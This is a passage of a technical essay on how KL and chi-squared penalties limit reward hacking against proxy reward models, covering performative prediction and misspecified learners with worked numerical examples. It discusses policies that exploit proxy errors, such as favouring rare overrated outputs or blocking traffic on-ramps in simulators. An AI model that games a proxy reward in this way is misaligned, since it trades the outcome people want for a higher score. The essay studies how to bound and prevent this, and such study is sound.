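| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

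The more cautious methods do better in this example because the proxy overrates the rarest output. If C's true reward were 3 and B's were 0, the order would reverse, with mean true rewards of 1.26 for the KL penalty, 0.93 for chi-squared and 0.5 for the quantilizer. Both cases have the same π0 and r̂, so we can't tell from these which case we are in.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which caution helps for statistical reasons. The base policy chooses among four actions. Half of the time it takes a safe action worth 1/2, and it takes each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One rare action is worth 1, and the other rare action and the fourth action are worth 0. With substantial probability, the data contain neither rare action, so the developer can't tell which is good and may fit a reward model that swaps their values.

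For n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL-regularized policy then takes the bad rare action 60% of the time. Its mean true reward is 0.20, below the base policy's 0.26. With a chi-squared penalty and the same β, the policy takes that action 3% of the time and its mean true reward is 0.48, close to the safe action's 0.5. A larger β improves the KL-regularized policy in this example, raising its mean true reward to 0.42 at β = 0.2. But Huang and colleagues construct a more complicated example in which no β works well for the KL penalty.

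Their algorithm modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to preference data by treating β·log(π/π0) as the reward. They add the ratio π/π0 to the logarithm, which amounts to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. They prove that the resulting policy can compete with any policy that the base data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that the family of policies contains the optimum and that preferences follow the standard Bradley–Terry model. They also show that a guarantee this strong is impossible for more general preferences.

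They tested the method on summarization with a model of one billion parameters and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | Win rate with chi-squared | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting, the difference between the two is smaller than the standard errors. The new method is much less sensitive to a poor choice of β or to excessive training. This is partly because including chi-squared makes the penalty stronger, so the same β holds the policy closer to its base. The experiment doesn't compare the two methods at equal divergence.

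### A guarantee for the true reward

Limiting the error does not by itself show that the new policy is better. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds the assumption that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ on states and actions from the base policy. It defines reward hacking as the case where a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the new policy in the three-output example is hacking at β = 0.5 but not at β = 1, even though the correlation under the new policy is already negative at β = 1.

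Let Δr̂ and Δr be the changes in mean proxy and true reward from the base policy, and let σ_r̂ and σ_r be the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. They prove that

Δr/σ_r ≥ (1/ρ)·[Δr̂/σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

To prove this, we standardize both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The standardized proxy minus ρ times the standardized true reward then has variance 1 − ρ². Applying the chi-squared bound to this difference gives the result.

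In the Gaussian example, ρ is 0.71. At β = 2, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.19, and the actual rise is 0.5. At β = 1, the guaranteed minimum change is −0.53, and the actual change is +1. So the theorem can guarantee an improvement near the base policy, but its lower bound soon becomes too loose to be useful as the policy moves away. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems where a better policy exists but the lower bound can never be positive.

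If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved, regardless of the errors elsewhere. A developer can check this using a correlation and a standard deviation estimated from labeled base outputs, along with the new policy's mean proxy reward and its divergence from the base policy. But the divergence has to cover everything the reward depends on, including the states the policy reaches.

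### Close in actions, far apart in states

In the online store, raising the chance of leaving from 1% to 10% per page made most runs leave the site. The KL divergence between these two distributions is only 0.14 nats, and a penalty on the average divergence per action would count no more than that.

The mismatch can get worse over longer tasks. If the chance of leaving a safe state rises from 0.1% to 0.2% per step, the divergence is 0.0004 nats per step, but over 1,000 steps the share of runs that leave rises from 63% to 86%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no penalty based on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their result covers KL, chi-squared and other measures of the same type. Summing the divergence over the run would count more of the change. For the store, the total is about 1.3 nats.

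One proposal is to penalize divergence between occupancy measures instead, so that the penalty also covers the states visited. For a chatbot that writes one reply to each prompt, this is equivalent to penalizing divergence in the replies alone, since the policy doesn't choose the prompts. With KL, the equivalence also holds token by token, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. It generally fails for an agent that browses the web or uses tools, because the environment can be random and many routes can lead to the same state.

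An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The classifier's output estimates the log-ratio of the two measures, and they compute the penalty from that. They tested this in simulators where optimizing the proxy does serious harm. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed, and autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps so that highway cars go faster. In the glucose simulator, the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. This table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

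| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | Tomato-watering grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
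| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The glucose results are the most convincing. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing divergence from the base policy's actions did not improve on the base policy, while penalizing divergence from its occupancy achieved most of the possible gain. In the traffic simulator, the action penalty worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalty.

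What the occupancy measure includes also matters. A chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18 in traffic, barely better than the base policy and much worse than a penalty on actions. The theorem allows a penalty on states alone only if the reward doesn't depend on the action.

These results are for the best strength of each kind of penalty, chosen using the true reward, which a developer may not be able to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice.

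### What KL penalties have done in practice

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements for language models. In its gold-model experiments, the proxy score kept rising as the KL divergence grew, while the gold score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

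This fits the bounds, which depend on how far the policy has moved from the base policy but not on why it stopped. A policy that stops at 4 nats because of a penalty has the same guarantee as one that stops there because training ended.

Later experiments are compatible with this. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a gold-model experiment on a language model. The base policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The best KL penalty raised the score to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94, but the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Training with a penalty clearly beat training without one, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it beat stopping unpenalized training at the right moment.

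Kwa and colleagues tried to reconcile the falling gold score with their finding of light tails. If the errors were light-tailed and independent, the true reward should have kept rising. They favor the explanation that the errors were not independent, because features that inflate a proxy's score may also make a text worse. They leave open the possibility that the older proxies had heavier tails than the open models they tested, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

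It is also not entirely clear which divergence developers have been penalizing. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can compute the KL divergence of a language model exactly, so training code estimates it from samples. An estimator can be right on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction, depending on where the code inserts it. Subtracting the simplest estimator, the log-ratio log(π/π0), from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it directly to the training loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty doesn't pull the policy toward its base.

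GRPO, a popular algorithm, adds a different KL estimator to the loss. The formula Shah and colleagues derive implies that the estimator's average gradient for each token is that of KL(π0‖π), which swaps the two policies. For an output with base probability 10⁻⁸ that the new policy chooses half the time, KL(π‖π0) is 8.5 nats but KL(π0‖π) is only 0.7. The swapped divergence averages over the base policy's outputs, so rare outputs that a faulty proxy may favor have little effect on it.

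In math training, Shah and colleagues found that GRPO's version was stable, two other incorrect combinations caused instability or collapse, and the correct version gave better models. Because the rewards came from checking answers, these experiments don't measure protection against a faulty proxy. A developer who wants to use the KL bound should still estimate KL(π‖π0) for the finished policy rather than infer it from β.

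### The base policy's own errors

All of these bounds limit how much harm a fixed error function can add to the harm under the base policy, so they don't bound the total if the base policy's harm is unknown. If a developer checks 10,000 base outputs and finds no harmful ones, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A policy that makes no output more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy could still be harmful about 3% of the time.

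A small average error on base outputs isn't enough either. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, which is the gap between a policy's true reward and the best possible one. But for any fixed level of test error, a reward model that accurate can still lead to high regret under some data distributions. They show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for leaving the base policy.

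For example, suppose ordinary outputs are worth 0.5 and the proxy scores them correctly. One in 1,000 of the base policy's outputs is worth 0, but the proxy scores it 1. The proxy's mean absolute error is only 0.001, so it would look excellent in testing. But if the KL penalty coefficient β is below about 0.07, the optimized policy produces the worthless output most of the time. A larger β would prevent this, but it would equally suppress an equally rare output with the same score that really was worth 1.

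A further problem is that a language model's base policy is usually a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a policy close to an imitator is not necessarily close to the people it imitates. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor spreads its probability over many actions because it is uncertain what the person would do. It may give a 1-in-1,000 chance to something the person would do once in a trillion times. A policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but 27.6 nats from the person.

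Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized Bayesian imitator. In situations unlike any in its training data, some policies earn nearly the maximum reward at a small KL divergence from the imitator, even though the person being imitated would never act that way. Present systems are too weak to show the full effect, but Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the effect could matter in practice. They suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with a more cautious one. When it can't tell whether the person might take an action, the cautious imitator withholds probability from that action and asks for help. This remedy is so far only theoretical.

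## What does the penalty still protect when deployment changes the world?

The bounds on proxy error no longer hold once raters or the environment respond to the policy. The theory of such responses began with predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's opening example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a loan applicant it considers risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

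### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ be the parameter of a deployed model, and let D(θ) be the data distribution that the distribution map gives for it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[loss(z;θ)]

θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own deployment produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back.

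Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two properties can come apart. The coin can stand for the bank's problem. Each applicant has a feature X, which is 1 or −1, and the bank forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the effect of the feature itself, and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. Under squared loss, the performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². Retraining on data from a model θ gives the parameter μ + εθ, so the stable point is μ/(1 − ε), while the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε).

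Take μ = ε = 0.2. The static solution is the model the bank would fit if it ignored the effect of its own forecasts.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | Actual default rate for X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model is the only one whose forecasts are correct. The optimal model exaggerates, but this pushes outcomes toward the extremes and makes them easier to predict, which lowers its risk by more than the inaccuracy raises it. Its low risk therefore doesn't mean that applicants with X = 1 are better off, since its exaggerated forecasts cause them to default more often.

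### When retraining converges

The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* uses three constants to give a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data distribution can change when the model changes. If two models are a distance δ apart, the distributions they produce are at most εδ apart in earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The constant κ, which Perdomo and colleagues write as β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point or the model moves. The curvature γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upward around its minimum.

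If ε < γ/κ, retraining converges to a unique stable point. Two models a distance δ apart produce data that differ by at most εδ, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most κεδ. A difference in slope moves the minimum of a loss with curvature γ by at most that difference divided by γ. After one round of retraining, the two models are therefore at most δ·εκ/γ apart. Because ε < γ/κ, the factor εκ/γ is below 1, so every round brings the models closer.

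The threshold is tight in the sense that retraining can fail to converge whenever ε reaches γ/κ. It can also fail for an arbitrarily small ε if the loss has no curvature. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and every data point y equals εθ. If the current θ is positive, y is positive and the best response is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next best response is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two values forever.

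For the coin, γ and κ are equal, so the threshold is 1 and the sensitivity of 0.2 is below it. Each round shrinks the distance to the stable point to a fifth, and the bank's parameter goes from 0.2 to 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who adjust their features to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

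Convergence guarantees little about risk unless the stable point is also near the optimum. A second theorem bounds the distance between them by 2·L_z·ε/γ, where L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. If the bank's forecasts must be valid probabilities, this bound is 0.2 for the coin, and the actual distance is 0.083.

### A penalty toward the starting point

Now suppose the bank adds a penalty of (θ − 0.2)² to the loss, which pulls the model toward the static solution. Retraining on data from θ then gives the average of 0.2 + 0.2θ and 0.2, or 0.2 + 0.1θ. Retraining converges faster, because each round shrinks the distance to the stable point to a tenth of what it was, instead of a fifth. But the penalty also moves the stable point from 0.25 to 0.222, farther from the optimum of 0.333, which raises the performative risk there from 0.1875 to 0.191.

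For stronger responses, the penalty can determine whether retraining converges. Suppose a navigation app forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a road, drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long, and the actual delay averages 50 − 1.5θ. A forecast of 20 minutes is both stable and optimal. But if the app starts at 22 and retrains, its forecasts go to 17, 24.5, 13.25 and 30.1, swinging further each time. With a penalty of (θ − 22)², the forecasts go to 19.5, 21.4, 20.0 and 21.0 and settle at 20.6, which is slightly too high because the actual delay is then 19.1 minutes.

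Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty, which is quadratic and centered on the initial model, makes retraining converge if ε is below 1 and the loss is convex, even if the loss lacks curvature. With a suitably chosen weight, the performative risk at the limit exceeds the minimum by an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε). The penalty adds curvature but does not make the loss more responsive to the data, so in the argument above it increases γ without changing the slope difference κεδ. This is why it also works for the navigation app, whose sensitivity of 1.5 is too high for their result to apply.

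The penalty could also improve accuracy if the starting point were in the right place. In the coin example, a penalty of the same weight toward 0.4 would put the stable point exactly at the optimum. But the bank would need to know ε to choose 0.4, and its old data contain no information about ε.

### Policies in a responsive environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the framework to policies. Deploying a policy π changes the rewards and may also change the transition probabilities between states. π is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment π creates. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each policy is evaluated in the environment it creates.

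Their smallest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable, because both actions then have a reward of 1/2, so switching gains nothing. Choosing a with probability 1/4 is better, with an average reward of 1/2 + ε/8, because the reward for b is higher when the policy sometimes chooses a. But that policy isn't stable, because a developer who retrained in the environment it produces would see only that b has a higher reward than a, and would drop a.

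We can add a KL penalty to this example, although Mandal and colleagues do not. Let ε = 0.2, and suppose the developer repeatedly measures the two rewards and then computes the optimal KL-regularized policy for them. If the base policy chooses each action half the time, the exponential tilt makes the next probability of a equal to 1/(1 + exp(0.4θ/β)).

| Base policy's share of a | β | Share of a after many rounds | Average reward |
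|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 34% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.05 | alternates between 3% and 44% | 0.505 and 0.510 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 69% | 0.447 |
| No penalty | – | 0% | 0.500 |
| Optimal policy | – | 25% | 0.525 |

A strong penalty makes the process converge, as in the navigation example, but a weak one makes it cycle. Once the policy has almost stopped choosing *a*, the two actions yield nearly the same reward, and the penalty pulls the policy back toward choosing them equally. The reward after convergence depends on the base policy. A base policy that chooses *a* 50% of the time happens to keep the new policy near the optimum, whereas one that chooses *a* 90% of the time leaves it with less reward than it would get without a penalty.

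Mandal and colleagues subtract (λ/2)·‖d‖² from the expected reward, where d is the occupancy measure, which gives later visits less weight. This term is smallest when the visits are spread evenly, so it favors variety whatever the earlier policy did, unlike a penalty toward a base policy. In the proof, it supplies curvature, which the expected reward lacks because it is linear in d. The proof is harder than the one for predictions because a change in the environment's dynamics also changes which occupancy measures are possible. Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem by studying the dual, an equivalent optimization whose set of allowed solutions stays fixed.

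They prove that repeated optimization converges to a stable point of the regularized problem if λ is large enough for the environment's sensitivity. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed dynamics and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, the required λ is about 76,000. If rewards are at most 1, the discounted total reward is at most 10, so with a λ that large the policy would do little except spread out its visits. They also prove that when the sensitivity is small, a suitable λ brings the result close to the best performance without regularization.

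In the experiments, much weaker regularization was enough for convergence. The learner steers a shared character through a grid where some cells reduce its reward, while other agents can give up some of their own reward to override its moves. These agents respond to the learner's policy, and a setting controls how abruptly. With λ = 1, repeated optimization failed to converge when the response was very abrupt. At a moderate setting, it converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ grew. The tests measured how much the policy still changed from round to round, so they support the claim about convergence but don't show how good the final policies were.

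When the learner knows the new environment only from samples, overlap becomes a problem again, because the learner can observe the environment only through the policy it has deployed. The theorem for this case therefore assumes that the best policy for the new environment visits each state-action pair at most a constant factor more often than the deployed policy does.

Mandal and colleagues remark that any regularizer with enough curvature would work as well as theirs. A squared distance from the base policy's occupancy measure has the same curvature, so penalizing that distance should also make retraining converge. But the proof gives no reason to prefer the base policy over any other reference point.

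### Larger environments and optimal policies

The threshold for λ in the original theorem grows with the number of states, which rules out large environments. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state and action by a list of features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The conditions in its convergence theorem depend on the number of features and on how well they distinguish occupancy measures, and no longer explicitly on the number of states. However, this theorem also requires the sensitivity of the dynamics to stay below a fixed limit that does not depend on λ, so a stronger regularizer cannot make up for dynamics that are too sensitive.

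Both papers find stable policies by repeated optimization. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead reports the first algorithm that provably reaches optimal policies in polynomial time. The method estimates how performance changes with the policy by comparing slightly different policies, each in the environment it creates, so the estimate includes the environment's response as well as the direct effect of the change. Repeated optimization misses that response because it treats the current environment as fixed.

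The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly, every state to receive enough visits under any policy, and the regularizer to outweigh the environment's response. Under these conditions, a policy that no small change can improve is also the best policy overall under the regularized objective. However, if the environment responds strongly and λ has to be large, that policy could still earn much less reward than another.

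The regularizer is again not a penalty toward a base policy. It rewards entropy, which amounts to a KL penalty toward choosing all actions equally often. But the two kinds of penalty are closely related, because

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = E_π[r + β·log π0] − β·E_π[log π]

The last term is the entropy bonus, so a KL penalty toward π0 is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β·log π0, which does not change with the deployed policy. Chen and Huang's argument may carry over if π0 gives every action a reasonable probability. For a language model, the argument would be much less useful, because log π0 is very negative for most texts and their analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

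### Stability without a limit on the response

The theorems so far assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, but real responses can jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Among public school students in Wisconsin, actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff.

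If the response to the forecast jumps, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, and a forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining on the latest data alternates between the two forever. Even when the response is smooth, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable if ε is above the convergence threshold, according to a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that Farina and Perdomo cite.

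They avoid both problems by allowing a mixture, in which the developer picks one of several models at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. The developer finds one by running a no-regret algorithm, which is any method whose average loss over many rounds is eventually no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In each round the developer deploys the current model, observes the data and updates the model. The mixture that gives equal weight to every model from the run is approximately stable for any distribution map.

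The proof relies on the developer choosing each model before seeing the data it produces. Lucky and unlucky draws therefore cancel out on average, leaving only the algorithm's average regret, the gap between its loss and that of the best fixed model. For convex losses and ordinary gradient descent, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. If the loss also has curvature, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/T. In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest makes the forecasts approach the optimal value, 1/2.

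This result weakens the case for the penalty, because convergence was the only thing it reliably provided. A developer can get stability without a fixed reference model by averaging over many rounds. This requires a deployment in every round, and each one exposes people to a model that may be poor. In related work, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments needed. But a stable mixture isn't necessarily a good one, because stability is defined by comparing the mixture with other models only on the data that the mixture itself produced.

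### Two parts of the error

None of these theorems establishes how far a KL penalty limits proxy error when deployment changes the world. The following derivation, which does not come from the papers above, extends the earlier bounds to that case.

Write r_π(x) for the true reward of output x when the developer has deployed π, and e_π(x) = r̂(x) − r_π(x) for the proxy error in that world. The reward model is frozen, so r̂ has no subscript. Adding and subtracting the old error function gives

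E_π[e_π] = E_π[e_π0] + E_π[r_π0 − r_π]

The first term is the old error function averaged over the new outputs, and the change-of-measure bounds still apply to it. The second term is the average fall in the true reward of those outputs caused by the world's response. The proxy does not appear in the second term, so even a reward model that was perfect under the base policy would not protect against this fall.

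To bound the second term, we need to assume something about the response. Let TV(π,π0) be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. Suppose that deploying π lowers the true reward of any output by at most ε·TV(π,π0). A standard inequality says that TV is at most √(KL/2). If the old error is also sub-Gaussian with constant σ, then the mean error rises by at most

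(σ + ε/2)·√(2·KL)

So under this assumption the penalty protects against both parts of the error, and the guarantee has the same form as before. But labels from the base policy carry information about σ but none about ε, because they all come from a single point on the distribution map and ε describes what happens when the developer moves away from it.

Suppose the raters who like replies with citations approve 70% of those replies and 50% of the others, and the base policy cites a source in 10% of its replies. The reward model predicts approval rates of 72% and 50%, so it is nearly perfect. Optimization changes only the share of replies with citations, and a smaller β gives a larger share.

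Raters might respond gradually or suddenly as citations become more common. If they respond gradually, their approval of replies with citations falls by 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of replies that contain citations. If they respond suddenly, approval stays at 70% until that share reaches 15%, then drops to 40%.

| Replies with citations | β | KL, in nats | Mean proxy | True approval, gradual response | True approval, sudden response |
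|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base policy) | – | 0 | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.544 | 0.528 | 0.480 |
| 60% | 0.085 | 0.75 | 0.632 | 0.440 | 0.440 |

At a share of 60%, the mean error is 0.192. Only 0.012 of this comes from the old error function, which is within the KL bound of 0.014 for a fixed error function. The remaining 0.18 comes from the change in the raters, and a density cap or a chi-squared penalty would not have accounted for it either.

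With the gradual response, a stronger penalty solves the problem, since at a share of 20% the policy is slightly better than the base policy. With the sudden response, the same penalty leaves the policy worse than the base policy, even though the KL divergence is only 0.04 nats. The sensitivity ε is 0.6 for the gradual response and 6 for the sudden one, but a developer with a million labels from the base policy could not tell which applies. Even a trial of the 60% policy would not distinguish them, because both responses give the same result there.

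### What a known response makes possible

Old data are more useful if the developer knows how people will respond. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) study binary classifiers whose predictions change the probability of the label. In their main model, the new probability is a·p + b, where p is the old probability and a and b depend on the prediction. If the learner knows a and b, it can estimate the performative risk without bias from old data alone. Any family of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary setting then remains learnable. They prove a similar result for changes in the inputs if the learner knows the density ratio between new and old data and this ratio has an upper limit.

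They also consider a learner who knows the constants in the response only to within certain intervals. They show that for any learning algorithm, there is a case in which, with probability at least one half, the risk exceeds the best possible by at least a quarter of the intervals' total width. If the widths add up to 0.2, this lower bound is 0.05, however many old data points the learner has. More data reduce the sampling error, but not this bound or the second term in the split.

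Their experiments include a simulated placebo effect, in which telling patients that their disease will progress makes progression more likely. When the effect is strong, their method approaches perfect accuracy by predicting the outcome that the prediction brings about. A policy trained on live ratings could gain in a similar way if some replies made raters easier to please. A low performative risk, or a high performative reward, is therefore useful only if the score still measures what people want after they have responded to the deployed model.

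### Where the framework fits a frozen reward model

Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction, since the policy determines which states and actions appear in the data. In this broad sense, the framework covers every policy trained against a reward model. But it adds little when the policy gives single replies and raters don't react. The developer already knows exactly how the policy maps to its outputs, because that map is the policy itself. The remaining difficulty is the proxy's error on those outputs.

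Stability also means less when the reward model is frozen. The optimal KL-regularized policy stays optimal for r̂ however people respond, so repeating the optimization gives the same policy, and it is always stable by the proxy. In the citation example, the policy that cites sources in 60% of its replies would never change, even though its approval had fallen to 44%.

The convergence theorem becomes relevant if the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, because each reward model then influences the data for the next one through the policy. A larger penalty coefficient β makes the policy's outputs less sensitive to the reward model, as the theorem requires. If two reward models differ by at most δ on every output, the probabilities their optimal policies give any output differ by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β). For δ = 0.1, this bound is 1.2 when β = 1 and 7.4 when β = 0.1. The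 theorem also requires curvature in the reward model's parameters, which neural networks generally lack.

The basic framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, no matter what the developer deployed earlier. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, but a penalty toward the base policy does not by itself account for that history. Raters who have caught invented citations will probably keep checking after the developer withdraws the policy that wrote them. If they continue to approve only 40% of replies with citations, the base policy's approval falls from 52% to 49%, even though the KL divergence is zero.

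## Does collecting new data from the current policy restore the assumption?

When labels from the base policy provide little information about a new policy, a developer can label the new policy's outputs, refit the proxy to them and optimize again. The new labels are representative of that policy, but the next optimization changes the policy, so they start to go out of date too. This cycle may never converge, and if it does, the final policy may be far from the best one.

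### A Bayesian learner that produces its own data

The same cycle can arise in ordinary Bayesian learning, with no separate proxy or penalty. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study a learner who repeatedly chooses an action x, observes a consequence y, and updates a belief about how consequences depend on actions. The true distribution p_true(y|x) never changes, but the learner's model may be misspecified. If the learner chooses each action with probability π(x), the mismatch between a parameter value θ and the truth is

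K(π,θ) = Σ_x π(x)·KL( p_true(·|x) ‖ p(·|x,θ) )

This is the same criterion that defined the best-fitting parameter earlier, except that the inputs now come from the learner's own policy. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a policy and a belief such that every action the policy uses is optimal given the belief, and the belief gives probability only to values of θ that minimize K(π,θ). The name refers to Nash's equilibrium from game theory and Berk's 1966 work on where the posterior of a wrong model settles.

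Their pricing example shows how such a learner can go wrong. A monopolist can charge 2, which sells 34 units on average and earns 68, or 10, which sells 2 units on average and earns 20. The monopolist believes that average sales at price p equal a − bp, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges.

If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting line would have a = 40 and b = 3. That line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist would switch. If it always charged 10, every best-fitting line would predict at least 26 sales at a price of 2, so the monopolist would switch back. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other, while believing that a = 40 and b = 10/3 and therefore expecting a revenue of 66.7 at either price.

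The monopolist's actual average revenue is also 66.7. An auditor comparing forecast with actual revenue would find no error on average, even though the forecast for the high price is more than three times too high. The two errors cancel because the monopolist rarely charges that price.

Performative stability similarly requires a model to fit the data that its own deployment produces. But performative prediction usually concerns settings where deploying the model changes how people behave, whereas here customers' response to each price stays the same and only the mix of prices changes. The monopolist's posterior is also a valid application of Bayes' rule to the observed sales, but the data set itself depends on what the monopolist believes.

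Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and consequences are finite and the model meets some regularity conditions. They also show that if behavior settles down, it settles on an equilibrium, provided that small random changes to the payoffs make behavior vary smoothly with beliefs. They do not show that behavior always settles down. Their partial converse holds only for suitably chosen priors and lets the learner make mistakes that vanish over time.

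*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) gives an example in which endless new data never corrects a learner's mistake. The learner repeatedly chooses between two actions and observes y, which is 0 or 1. The first action pays 1 − y and the second pays y. The learner thinks its choice has no effect on y, but y equals 1 with probability 3/4 after the first action and 1/4 after the second. Each action therefore makes the other look better. The learner keeps switching forever, but in the long run it takes each action half of the time and believes that y equals 1 with probability 1/2. It expects to earn 1/2 per round, while either action earns 1/4 on average.

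In another example, with three actions, even the frequencies never settle. The learner cycles through the actions, and each cycle takes longer than the last by a constant factor, because new observations change the overall frequencies less and less. Such cycles can't occur when the model has a single parameter between 0 and 1, and under some further conditions the belief then converges to an equilibrium.

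Tempering doesn't change where these learners end up. Esponda and colleagues show that after t rounds, the posterior is roughly the prior times exp(−t·K(π_t,θ)), where π_t records how often the learner has taken each action. Tempering with a learning rate η replaces t with ηt. For any fixed η, the belief still concentrates on the same parameter values, so the equilibria are the same. A smaller η only makes the learner react more slowly at first.

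For tasks with several steps, *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) weights the mismatch by how often the learner visits each state and takes each action there. In one example, a worker does not realize that layoffs are more common when jobs are scarce. She does much of her job hunting in bad times, so she becomes too pessimistic and accepts wages that are too low.

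### Refitting a proxy round by round

A small example shows how a penalty affects the cycle. Suppose the policy's outputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean x and a small fixed variance. The base policy has x = 0. The true reward is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1, and the proxy is r̂ = θx. The developer subtracts a penalty of (c/2)·x². This is a KL penalty, since the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means.

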